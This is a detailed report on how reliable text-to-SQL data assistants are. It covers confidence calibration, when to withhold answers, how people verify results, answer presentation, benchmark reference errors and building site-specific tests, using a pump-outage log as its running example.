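The easiest check is to ask the model how confident it is. Its stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In Voss's tests of direct reading, five models stated an average confidence of 89% to 99.5%, but only 66% to 76% of their answers were right. GPT-4o had both the highest accuracy and the highest stated confidence, but its confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance.

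Adjusting a model's confidence scores can make them calibrated without making them useful. If a model is right on 70% of questions, attaching "70% sure" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to hold back. Voss found that standard adjustments nearly closed the gap between Llama 3.3 70B's confidence and its accuracy, but did not improve how well its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. Taking account of table size and question complexity did improve the ranking.

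A site can train its own estimator on past queries that people have marked right or wrong. In Richardson's tests, trained models ranked queries about as well as GPT-4o did on databases included in their training, with scores of 77% to 80%, but fell to about 66% on new ones. The training examples also need to resemble the questions people ask. Lee trained an estimator only on answers to questions that could be answered from the data. It did not learn to give low scores to answers when the assistant should have declined the question, and it did worse than the simple hand-made score it replaced.

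### When to withhold an answer

Abstention gives up some right answers to stop some wrong ones. How many are worth giving up depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ and a withheld one counts as 0, then showing an answer that is right with probability $p$ is worth $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. The assistant should show it if

$$p \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

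If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. If it does four times as much harm, the threshold is 80%, and if it does nine times as much, 90%. A wrong answer that leads to a needless two-day pump overhaul may well be in the 90% group. If an analyst can supply a withheld answer the next day, and a late answer is worth half as much as an immediate one, the 80% threshold rises to 90% because withholding does less harm.

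*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to questions about hospital records. Small classifiers read the agent's reasoning, queries and results and estimated the chance that it was right. With the 50% threshold, the share of questions a GPT-4o agent answered fell from 84% to 55%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 54% to 69%. Per 100 questions, that is about 22 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer right ones. At the higher thresholds, the system withheld nearly every answer, which was correct given how often the agent was wrong but would make the assistant unusable in a hospital.

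A check that rarely rejects right answers may still not be worth running if it also accepts most wrong ones. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) work through an older experiment in which GPT-4 reviewed 100 plans for a robot. It rejected only one of the 55 good plans, but it also rejected only seven of the 45 bad ones.

The same sums work for an assistant that answers questions about outages. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a check flags 60 of these along with 90 right ones:

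| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 850 answers that pass, 40 (4.7%) are wrong, compared with 10% before the check. An analyst who spends ten minutes on each flagged answer finds 60 errors in 25 hours. If the assistant withholds the flagged answers instead, people lose 90 right ones. Those make up 60% of the flagged answers, so withholding is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

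Suppose a better model gets only 20 of the 1,000 answers wrong, and the check still flags 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The check then flags 110 answers, of which only 12 are wrong. Only 0.9% of the unflagged answers are wrong, but an analyst who finds nothing wrong in about eight out of nine reviews may stop looking closely.

A second check may help less than expected in the original case. If it also caught 60% of errors, independently of the first, it would reduce the 40 remaining errors to 16. But if most of those 40 answers used repair time instead of downtime, and the second check also uses the repair-time column, all 40 could pass again.

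## Presenting answers to people who must act on them

Automatic checks miss some wrong answers, and only the person who asked can still catch those. That person often can't read SQL. *Talk Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that most business assistants run code and return a result, which leaves validation to users who may lack the expertise to see subtle errors. But a site manager can read a list of outages and may remember that one was a drill, so a good answer includes something like that list for the manager to check.

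### How people check an analysis

People who know SQL check a generated query mostly by reading it. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), 13 of 16 SQL users traced the query clause by clause, 13 ran it to see whether the output looked right, and only three compared individual output rows with the task. Someone who can't read the query can check only the output, and a wrong maximum looks as plausible as the right one.

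Showing the query does not guarantee a correct answer, even when users can read SQL. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025), 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL were given 12 BIRD questions. Ten wrote their own queries, and the other ten used a commercial GPT-4o assistant that displayed its query for them to read and edit. The assistant's users took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for the others. With so few people, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks from 18 points to 14 without one person whose system kept timing out.

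Of the assistant group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran without errors and returned a believable result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten users submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted people with the surname Adams, such as Douglas Adams, and returned 39 instead of 21. People's positive remarks while working did not reliably predict a right answer. Every question also came with a hint about which columns to use, and a manager wouldn't have that hint.

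*How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) observed 22 employees of a software company as they reviewed analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The reviewers could see the explanation, the code, the original data and the tables from each step. In 41 of 52 reviews, they started with the assistant's procedure, and they often turned to the data once something looked wrong. One analysis was supposed to list the five top-rated Nivea products but missed the brand "Nivea Men". A reviewer suspected an error because the list included products rated below 5, although the original table had more than five products with a rating of 5.

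Following the assistant's procedure also misled people. One reviewer used the explanation and code to work out the expected result, found that the assistant's answer matched it, and approved the answer even though it was wrong. The check was circular because the expected result came from the same faulty steps.

Many people barely check AI output. In *TableTalk* (2025), participants built spreadsheets with AI tools and did very little testing. Evaluators later found errors in the formulas.

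### When people accept wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) measured how the presentation of an answer affects whether people accept it. In the experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two options, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw a prepared answer from a fictional assistant, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. These are the shares of people who gave the right answer:

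| Shown with the answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether or not it was right. Sources helped both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. The study used questions that most people get wrong unaided, so people probably did worse than they would at work.

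The best presentation depends on how often the assistant is right. When it is right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, showing sources alone gives the most right answers, about 53%. If the same rates held for an assistant that is right 90% of the time, showing an explanation and sources together would give 74%, compared with 69% for sources alone. But people would also accept slightly more of the wrong answers, which matters if acting on them could do serious harm.

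Source links help only people who open them, and 189 of the 308 people never did. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources also spent about a minute longer per question, but they chose to open them, so they may have been more careful to begin with. People accepted 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it contradicted itself, for instance by giving population figures that didn't fit the conclusion.

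Explanations did better in a study of logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, divided 80 students into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them and wrong on four:

| Shown to the student | Questions right | Followed the AI when it was right | Gave the right answer when the AI was wrong |
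|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and AI's probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

Only the group given the AI's explanations did better than the AI's own 60%, and even these students recovered from fewer than half of its errors.

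An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can check each step of the explanation against the text. A reader can't check "Pump A had the most downtime, with 385 minutes" this way, because the evidence is in records they can't see. The explanations about Brazil had the same problem, unless people opened the links. Database answers will therefore probably resemble the LSAT case only if they come with the records and there are few enough records to read.

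Cohen and colleagues also tested visual puzzles, where explanations in words are harder to check against the picture. The explanations did not raise accuracy. Students who saw them recovered from 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for students who saw probabilities, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In a smaller study with 27 students, seeing the explanation after the answer raised confidence but not accuracy.

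*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people react to wrong answers and found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, such a warning did not change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better. A note such as "One of pump B's two outages has no recorded length" should therefore help more than a permanent general warning at the bottom of the screen. In another of the studies, people found an AI search tool more satisfying even when they made less accurate choices with it, so user satisfaction is not evidence of sound decisions.

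### What an answer can show

*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) recommends that every answer show the queries it ran, the records it read and the definitions it used. Managers need these details in ordinary words. Software should fill them in from the query and its result, because a model that writes them without these may describe a different query from the one that ran.

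The first detail is how many records the answer used, how many it left out, and why. Figures such as "25 of 400 outages" or "11 rows for 8 outages" reveal missing or repeated records. The evidence that this helps people is thin, but one reviewer of the Code Interpreter analyses noticed a problem when a merged table's row count didn't match a quick mental calculation.

Describing a query's filters in plain words helps readers spot a wrong date range, a wrong column or a condition that is too broad. "Authors whose name contains 'Adam' anywhere" would have given many readers a reason to pause. *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (2018) provides better evidence. It gave 35 people, who needed no expertise, questions about Wikipedia tables, including counts and superlatives. For each question, they saw up to seven possible queries, described in words and illustrated with highlighted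 cells, and had to pick the right one or say that none was right. They succeeded 78.4% of the time, but failed when they saw only the formal queries. Each question involved a single table, so participants did not have to understand joins.

*SQLucid* (2024) describes a tool that explains a query step by step and lets users edit the explanation. Ipeirotis and Zheng report that, in a study with 30 people, the tool's users completed 85% of tasks correctly, compared with 56% and 67% for users of two earlier tools. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that explanations and examples helped non-experts more than experts, and helped more with finding errors than with repairing them. A manager who spots a wrong filter should therefore be able to report it with one click, without fixing the query.

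*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* suggests linking each part of a query to the words in the question that it came from. If the question includes "in March" and no filter is linked to those words, the omission is easy to see. But the links can't reveal that the query left out a rule the question doesn't mention. If the site never counts drills as outages and the query fails to exclude them, a list of the applied filters still looks complete. The answer should therefore also state whether the query applied the site's usual exclusions, for example "Drills: included".

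An answer should name every tied record or group, which exposes a query that kept only one row. It should also give the runner-up and the margin. If a query without `DESC` puts pump B first with 240 minutes, readers can see the mistake when pump C follows with 255. If the log stores downtime as text, the longest outages are listed as 95, 30 and 240 minutes, so readers need the top three to see the error. The experiment with contradictory explanations suggests that people notice such conflicts at least some of the time.

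If the margin is small, one missing or duplicate record could change the winner. But the answer can be wrong even when the margin is large. For example, the join that counts W2 three times wrongly puts pump B 335 minutes ahead of pump A.

Showing when the data was last updated helps readers see whether a recent outage could be missing from the answer. If the database copies the log every night, the answer will not include a five-hour failure this morning. It also helps to show the date of the newest record. If the log was updated at 6 a.m. today but has no entries since April, the pumps may have run well, or technicians may have stopped filling in the form. These suggestions rest on common sense, since the studies of verification did not test update times.

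Finally, the answer should link to the rows themselves, including those the query excluded. Readers can then spot duplicates such as W7 and W8, drills that shouldn't count, and authors called Douglas. They need the excluded rows because they can't find an omission in a list of only the rows used. The reviewer who caught the missing Nivea products had gone back to the original table.

In the study of web tables, people who saw the relevant cells highlighted as well as descriptions took an average of 16.2 minutes for 20 questions, compared with 24.7 minutes for those who saw only descriptions, and were equally accurate. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026), eight people checked answers drawn from documents. They judged that one tool's extracts of evidence contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, but large extracts were hard to interpret.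 Without extracts, people often used keyword search instead. For a total based on 400 outages, a list of the supporting records could start with the longest outages, because errors in those change the total most.

*Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026), a survey, warns that too much information can overwhelm users, and cites evidence that they look for explanations mainly when a result surprises them. A manager may therefore not check a wrong answer that confirms what they already believed. Anything that could change the decision, such as a tie or a blank, should appear in the first lines, and the rest can go behind a link.

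A more open interface may help less than a builder expects. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), 16 people worked with an agent whose steps they could inspect and redirect. They found 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 in an ordinary interface, but succeeded at about the same share of tasks (53% and 50%).

### One answer, before and after

Suppose a manager asks on 7 May which pump was down longest since the start of March. An assistant that adds up every record in the outage log might reply:

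> Pump A was down longest, with 385 minutes of downtime.

The site has since defined "down longest" as total downtime and told the assistant how to treat suspected duplicates. A better reply would be:

> **Pumps A and C tie for the most recorded downtime, with 255 minutes each.** Pump B has 240 minutes, plus one outage of unknown length. If that outage lasted more than 15 minutes, pump B comes first.
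>
> Measure: total minutes out of service, 1 March to 6 May 2026. Drills: none marked in the log.
>
> Records: 8 found, 6 added up. Left out: W5 (no length recorded) and W8 (looks like a second copy of W7). If W8 is a separate outage, pump A has 385 minutes.
>
> Log last updated: 7 May 2026, 6:00 a.m. Newest record: 6 May.
>
> Open all 8 records

The first reply would probably lead the manager to send a crew to pump A. The second gives the manager two questions, about W5 and W8, that a technician may be able to answer in a few minutes. It is much longer, but a manager in a hurry can stop after the first paragraph and still know that there is no clear winner.

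### Two assistants in the field

*How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?* (Nakamura and Eguchi, 2026) reports on a chatbot for engineers who built and ran a large temporary network at a trade show in Tokyo. Over two weeks, 105 engineers used it for 4,007 exchanges. It ran on GPT-4.1 and could search design documents, send commands to network devices and read the project's tickets. Users rated 389 of its responses and marked 68.1% of those as helpful.

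The engineers sometimes asked for information the chatbot had no access to. One gave it a device's network name and asked which product it was, but the chatbot had no list matching names to products. Another asked for the names of people on the operations team and got entirely wrong ones. A third asked which tickets belonged to a certain organization. The chatbot did have access to the tickets, but it made up every ticket in its reply, and Nakamura and Eguchi could not find out why.

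A list that software copies directly from the ticket system can't include an invented ticket. If the model writes the list, linking each ticket number to its record would at least let readers who click spot an invented one.

Specialists from equipment vendors marked only 43.8% of the responses they rated as helpful, compared with about 70% for the other two groups. They had received only slides about the chatbot, while the others had heard an explanation of how it worked. Nakamura and Eguchi think this is why the specialists more often asked for things the chatbot couldn't do, although the specialists gave only 32 ratings and also differed from the other groups in other ways. An assistant for outage records could reduce such requests by listing on its opening screen which logs and dates it can read and which measures it can compute.

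The second assistant helps maintenance staff on a Bosch production line find the cause of a fault and the next repair step. *SuSi-RAG* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it gave 10,664 answers in eight months, each with links to source documents. Users flagged 529 answers, and experts confirmed that 400 of them, or 3.75% of all answers, were wrong. Nobody checked the other 10,135 answers, so Zhang and colleagues call 96.25% an upper bound on accuracy.

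The true error rate depends on what share of wrong answers users notice and report. If users report a share *f* of them and experts confirm *C* wrong answers, the assistant gave about *C*/*f* wrong answers in all. With *C* = 400, the error rate is 3.75% if users reported every wrong answer, 7.5% if they reported half, and 15% if they reported a quarter. The published margin of error, 3.41% to 4.13%, accounts for chance but not for unreported errors.

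In an earlier test, experts rated the Bosch assistant's answers to 23 questions from 0 to 3, and the answers earned 84.1% of the possible points. This score suggests that users missed many faults or didn't report them, though it isn't an error rate, because partly correct answers earn points.

Error reports probably miss even more mistakes in totals and rankings. A technician who follows wrong repair advice often finds out because the machine still doesn't work, but one who overhauls the wrong pump because of a wrong ranking rarely does. A drop in reports may mean either that the assistant improved or that people stopped checking.

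User ratings leave the network chatbot's error rate even more uncertain. Engineers marked 124 responses as faulty and left 3,618 unrated. The share of faulty responses could be anywhere from 3%, if all the unrated ones were fine, to 93%, if none were. The engineers chose which responses to rate, so the 68.1% among rated responses may not hold for the rest.

### When a person must check

Someone should check an answer before acting on it if the expected loss from an error is larger than the cost of the check. If *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong answer and *c* the cost of checking, the rule is

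$$pL > c$$

Suppose overhauling the wrong pump wastes $3,000 of labor, and the pump that needed the work causes another $3,000 of lost production. An analyst can check the assistant's ranking of the pumps in half an hour, for $40. If 5% of such rankings are wrong, the expected loss is 0.05 × $6,000 = $300, so the check is worthwhile. It would remain so until the error rate fell below 40/6,000, or one in 150. If the same ranking only goes into a newsletter, where a mistake costs $20 to correct, the expected loss is $1 and the check isn't worth $40.

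This assumes the check always finds the error. If it finds only a share *d* of errors, the rule becomes $dpL > c$. If the check matched the 47.5% recovery rate of the students who read the AI's explanations, it would save about $143. If the analyst only glances at the answer and catches one error in ten, the check saves $30, which is less than it costs. The analyst should therefore check the answer against the records and whatever the technicians know about W5 and W8.

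The rule works best when a site applies it to kinds of questions in advance. Suppose people ask 1,000 questions, of which 50 lead to overhauls and 950 to decisions where a mistake costs $20. Again 5% of the answers are wrong, a check costs $40, and it catches 80% of errors:

| Policy | Cost of checks | Expected loss from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | $0 | $15,950 | $15,950 |
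| Check everything | $40,000 | $3,190 | $43,190 |
| Check the 50 overhaul questions | $2,000 | $3,950 | $5,950 |

Checking everything costs more than the errors do.

The hardest number to get is *p*, the probability that an answer is wrong. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute, and user reports give a figure that is too low. If a check costs $40 and a mistake costs $500, the check is worthwhile when *p* is above 8%. If the Bosch figures applied, the reported error rate of 3.75% would not justify the check. But if users had flagged only a quarter of the errors, the true rate would be 15%, and the site would need the check.

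*L* also varies from one answer to the next. If the two worst pumps really have nearly the same downtime, overhauling the wrong one wastes little. A mistaken overhaul wastes far more if it shuts down the whole site. If the same query runs every week, one careful check of it can serve many answers. Someone still has to repeat that check when the tables or definitions change, and to look for blanks and duplicates in new records.

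## Testing an assistant before and after release

A site needs an error rate for each kind of question to decide which answers a person must check. It can measure these rates by testing the assistant on the site's own records. Vendors usually quote public benchmark scores instead, which are of some use to a buyer but less informative than they appear.

### Current scores on public benchmarks

In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 had the highest score of any model on the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD, 80.04%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 72.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 about 70.9%. A group of data engineers and database students scored 92.96%, according to the benchmark's page, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*.

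Spider 2.0 is meant to be closer to company work. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and its queries can run to more than 100 lines. At the end of May 2026, the top scores on the leaderboard in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* were 90.31%, 86.28% and 84.10% for the 547-question version hosted by Snowflake. XLANG Lab has published the answers so that developers can score their own systems, but developers can also use them to tune a system until its answers match.

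It is hard to predict a system's benchmark score from its model alone. Three entries that used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 26%, 38% and 61%, depending on the software around it. A high score on one benchmark also does not guarantee a high score on another. CHESS, a system that scored 67% on BIRD in 2024, scored 1.28% on Spider 2.0-Snow with GPT-4o.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) criticizes Spider 2.0-Snow for asking too few questions about each database. The 547 questions are spread over 152 databases, and more than a third of those databases appear in only one question. A system can therefore do well without learning any company's tables thoroughly, even though learning them is most of the work at a real site.

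Newer benchmarks test data agents, which can search several systems and run several queries before they answer. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 54 questions, based on a study of six companies building such agents. The questions involve data in several databases, customer numbers that each system formats differently, facts in free text, and terms that the data doesn't explain. The best agent was right 57% of the time.

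*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) tested nine models on 33 questions about an invented company, asking each model every question three times, and reports scores by question type. On average, the models correctly answered 39.6% of the questions that combined several systems, but only 11.1% of the rankings and 6.2% of the superlatives. The questions about the longest recorded call and the total length of all calls were among the five hardest for every model. Because there were so few questions of each type, the percentages are rough and the order of the nine models is uncertain.

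Scores also depend on how the assistant gets to the data. *SynthCorp* (2026) tested three models on 256 tasks with generated company data. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the two open models in every setup, and its lead was larger when the models could search in several steps than when they had to answer at once. Older results can understate what current models can do. *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, 2026) reported that GPT-5 completed only 8.67% and 17% of the tasks in two interactive settings, but OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

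Some products are released without a public accuracy score. OpenAI had not published an accuracy benchmark for its Data agent when it launched the product in September 2026, according to Kerner. The company had compared the agent's results with those of its internal data tools but gave no figure. In the same week, Databricks published a comparison of its own retrieval agent with three other models on answer quality and speed. Neither company's customers could tell from this information how often a ranking of their pumps would be wrong.

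### Errors in the reference answers

A benchmark score is only as reliable as the reference queries used to compute it. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports faults in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%) from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD's development questions, and in 76 of the 121 examples (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public. OpenAI's o3 model first examined each example by running queries on the database. Two people then independently reviewed every example it flagged, and they also looked for similar faults elsewhere in the same databases.

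Models also make many of the errors found in the benchmarks' reference queries. Four of the Spider queries use `BETWEEN` in a way that omits the last day of a period. Others count rows twice after a join. The reference query for a BIRD question about the slowest lap at the French Grand Prix sorts the lap times as text. Liu and colleagues found a BIRD query that returns the youngest person for a question about the oldest.

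The audit defined faults broadly enough to include ambiguous questions, which made up about 30% of the faulty examples in Mini-Dev, and a faulty query can still return the right result. Other reviews of BIRD's development questions found lower rates. *MCI-SQL* (2026) describes corrections to 412 questions, about 27%, and an earlier review put the share of wrong reference queries at just under 7%. BIRD released a corrected set in November 2025. *SALUS* identified 109 questions whose old and new queries return different results, and the old query was wrong in all 109. XLANG Lab also updated its reference queries in October 2025, after the audited version, so the current error rates should be lower.

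Jin and Zhu took 100 BIRD development questions, corrected the 48 that had faults, and ran 16 systems on both versions to see how much the faults affected scores. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Another system fell from second place to eleventh. SFT CodeS-15B dropped from 56% to 52%, partly because its queries failed to remove duplicates on two questions where the original reference query had the same mistake.

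With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of sampling error of about 9 points either way, so the exact ranking would be unreliable even if every reference query were correct. The larger changes still matter to a buyer, because a system can gain points on a faulty benchmark by repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

Correct queries can also fail to match the reference result. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared execution accuracy with the verdicts of human experts on 585 queries and found that the two agreed on only 56%. On Mini-Dev, GPT-5 scored 55.7% on execution accuracy, and Alpha-SQL, a system built on an older open model, scored 69.4%. When a judge model decided whether each query answered the question, GPT-5 led by 88.9% to 81.1%.

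Systems trained for the benchmark gained less from this change in scoring, probably because they had learned its conventions. Google Cloud, for example, describes filtering BIRD's training questions before training a model to reach a top score. A company's own reference queries follow different conventions, and its assistant will not have been trained on them.

Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, found that for 20% to 23% of the development questions in three benchmarks, the result could depend on how a query handles tied rows. They rewrote the reference queries to return every tied row and scored them against the originals. The rewritten queries got 92.3% on Spider and 96.87% on BIRD, so an otherwise perfect assistant that named all tied records would have lost about 8 points on Spider and 3 on BIRD. BIRD's maintainers announced in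 July 2023 that the benchmark would accept answers with or without ties, but some of its reference answers still give only one winner, as in the question about the tallest superhero.

A buyer can use public scores to rule out a system that does badly on every benchmark, but a lead of a few points on BIRD is weak evidence that an assistant will make fewer mistakes with an outage log.

### Generating questions with known answers

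A site can build a better test from its own records. It starts with templates for each type of question, worded the way people at the site would ask:

| Type | Template |
|---|---|
| Lookup | What caused outage [record]? |
| Count | How many outages did pump [pump] have in [month]? |
| Total | How long was pump [pump] down in [month]? |
| Superlative | Which pump had the most downtime from [date] to [date]? |
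| Comparison | Was pump [pump] or pump [pump] down for longer in [month]? |
| No answer in the data | Which pump's downtime cost the most in [month]? |

A program fills in the blanks and runs a matching query to compute the answer. For the superlative, the query should return every pump that ties for first place. If `pump_outages` is a view containing the log without duplicates and cancelled jobs, the query could be:

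```
WITH totals AS (
  SELECT pump, SUM(downtime_min) AS total
  FROM pump_outages
  WHERE started_at >= '2026-03-01'
    AND started_at < '2026-05-07'
  GROUP BY pump
)
SELECT pump, total
FROM totals
WHERE total = (SELECT MAX(total) FROM totals);
```

It returns pumps A and C, with 255 minutes each.

*S3Eval* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used templates on a larger scale. Its program fills tables with random values, generates SQL queries and computes the answers. The user can set the number of rows, the share of repeated values and the kind of calculation. The model is given the SQL query as the question and has to answer it by reading the table, so a site would have to add ordinary wording.

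They also trained a small model on a million of these examples. Its accuracy dropped sharply on templates it had not seen and on tables of a different size. An assistant's accuracy can drop in the same way when a builder adjusts its prompt until it passes a test, so someone else should hold back a few templates for the final run.

The reference queries may use the same faulty definition as the assistant's queries, so somebody who knows the pumps should work out a few answers by hand from a small copy of the log. *Argo-Bench* points out that a benchmark on real data can measure only agreement with the people who wrote the answers. With invented records, the tester can choose the answer first and then create records that produce it.

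### Planting records that expose mistakes

A test on real data can miss a fault that happens not to affect the result. Jin and Zhu found that a query that sorted lap times as text still gave the right result, so they added an 11-minute lap to the database. With that lap included, the query ranks the times incorrectly.

The tester can do this for each likely mistake, with a separate copy of the log for each change so that a failure points to its cause. The wrong answers below come from faults described earlier, such as counting duplicates or treating blanks as zero:

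| Change to the log | Question | Right answer | Likely wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a 1,000-minute outage on pump A | Which outage was longest? | The new one | W2 or W3, from an old or partial copy |
| Add a 240-minute outage on pump A | Which pump had the longest single outage? | A, B and C | Only one of them |
| Delete the duration of W4 | What was pump A's average downtime? | 112.5 minutes, with one duration unknown | 75 minutes |
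| Add a second copy of W2 | Which pump had the most total downtime? | A and C, with 255 minutes each | B, with 480 minutes |

Adding a new maximum is the simplest of these changes and probably the most useful. The tester asks for the longest outage, adds a longer one and asks again. If the answer stays the same, the assistant did not use the new record. In a large log, the new record should go well past any row limit. If it is in position 4,000 of 5,000, for example, an assistant that sees only the first 1,000 rows will miss it. The last two changes catch mistakes that would otherwise appear only when somebody forgets to fill in a field or enters an outage twice.

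To check whether the test data can expose errors, the tester can break the reference query on purpose. Sorting in the wrong direction and keeping one row puts pump B first instead of A and C. Using `BETWEEN` with 6 May as the end date removes W7, which leaves pump C alone in first place. Both faults change the answer, so the test would catch them. But removing the condition that excludes cancelled jobs changes nothing, because this log has no cancelled jobs. The tester should add one, such as the cancelled 300-minute shutdown of pump C.

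Most test questions should have an answer that is hard to reach by accident, though a few with a true answer of zero are useful. Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *Taming SQL Complexity* that when a test database has little data, many different wrong queries return nothing and so match a reference query that also returns nothing.

### Rewording and repeating the questions

People won't phrase questions the way the template does, so each question should be tested in several versions, such as "Which pump was out of service the most?" and "worst pump for downtime since March?" If the assistant answers one version correctly and another wrongly, it may have interpreted one of them differently, and the tester has to decide whether that interpretation is valid.

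Some questions have more than one right answer. *NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends accepting several reference queries for such questions, as Pourreza and Rafiei suggested in 2023. The tester should list the acceptable readings before running the test, because a wrong answer is easy to excuse afterwards. For example, if the site has defined "down longest" as total downtime, only that reading counts. If it hasn't, the longest single outage and the highest average downtime are also acceptable, and the tester can record separately whether the assistant stated which reading it used.

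Asking a question several times in the same wording shows how consistent the assistant is. The data-agent benchmark with 54 questions uses five attempts at each, while *SynthCorp* and *The Era by Eon Benchmark* use three. An average of 80% could mean that the assistant always gets the same four fifths of the questions right, or that it has an 80% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. In the second case, the chance of five correct answers in a row to the same question is $0.8^5 \approx 33\%$. A manager who runs the same report every week needs to know which case applies.

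Repeats do not replace new questions, since the same misunderstanding tends to recur. The number of different questions determines most of the uncertainty.

When a test covers several sites or logs, the tester also has to choose how to average the results. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) gives the formula for the data-agent benchmark, which averages the questions within each of the 12 datasets and then averages the datasets. In a dataset with two questions, each question would count for 4.2% of the score, compared with 1.9% in a plain average over all 54 questions. Weighting sites equally makes sense if they matter equally, but the result is then sensitive to a few questions at the site with the fewest.

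### Scoring the answers

For most questions about records, an ordinary program can compare the assistant's answer with one computed from the records. The program should check the final reply as well as the query result, because a model can change a number when it writes the reply. The assistant should answer in its own words, since multiple-choice options inflate scores.

An assistant's count should match the correct count exactly after the grading program removes formatting such as commas. Formatting rules have to be fair, though. Jin and Zhu found that queries for seven Spider 2.0 questions could pass only if they removed quotation marks from the text, even though the questions never mentioned doing so.

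Averages need a small tolerance for rounding. If $y$ is the true value and the answer has one decimal place, the program can accept $\hat{y}$ when

$$|\hat{y} - y| \leq 0.05$$

A percentage tolerance is a bad way to grade counts. In a log of 400 outages, a 1% tolerance would allow any answer from 396 to 404, so the assistant could miss four records and still pass.

For superlatives, the scoring program should compare sets of names. If the right answer is {A, C}, then "C and A" is correct, while "A" is incomplete. A site that sends a crew to only one pump might give "A" partial credit, but it should report these cases separately so that missed ties are visible as well as the average score. For a top-ten list, the tester has to decide in advance whether the assistant must include everything tied for tenth place.

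The program should also count wrong answers and refusals separately, and score a refusal as right when the data can't answer the question.

A judge model can help score replies that are too varied for a program to score. How well it does this depends heavily on the underlying model. The judge from Pei and colleagues, using the same method each time, agreed with experts on 91.8% of queries with o3, 86.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 84.6% with DeepSeek-R1. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the test included only queries on which two experts had agreed.

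More information can help a strong judge but hurt a weak one. When Liu and colleagues added details about the tables, the share of correct Spider queries that GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected rose from 11.0% to 15.9%, while Claude Opus's share fell from 1.8% to 0.6%.

Changing the instructions can reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether pairs of queries were equivalent. After they changed the prompt and had it rewrite subqueries as joins, it recognized 95% of the equivalent pairs, up from 61%. But it recognized 84% of the non-equivalent pairs, down from 90%, so more wrong queries would pass even though the average improved. On an earlier set of real queries from a Microsoft business platform, 36% of the pairs that GPT-4 labeled as not equivalent were in fact equivalent.

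Even a fairly good judge is too inaccurate to measure a low error rate directly. If it accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, an assistant with true accuracy $t$ gets a score of

$$a = st + w(1-t)$$

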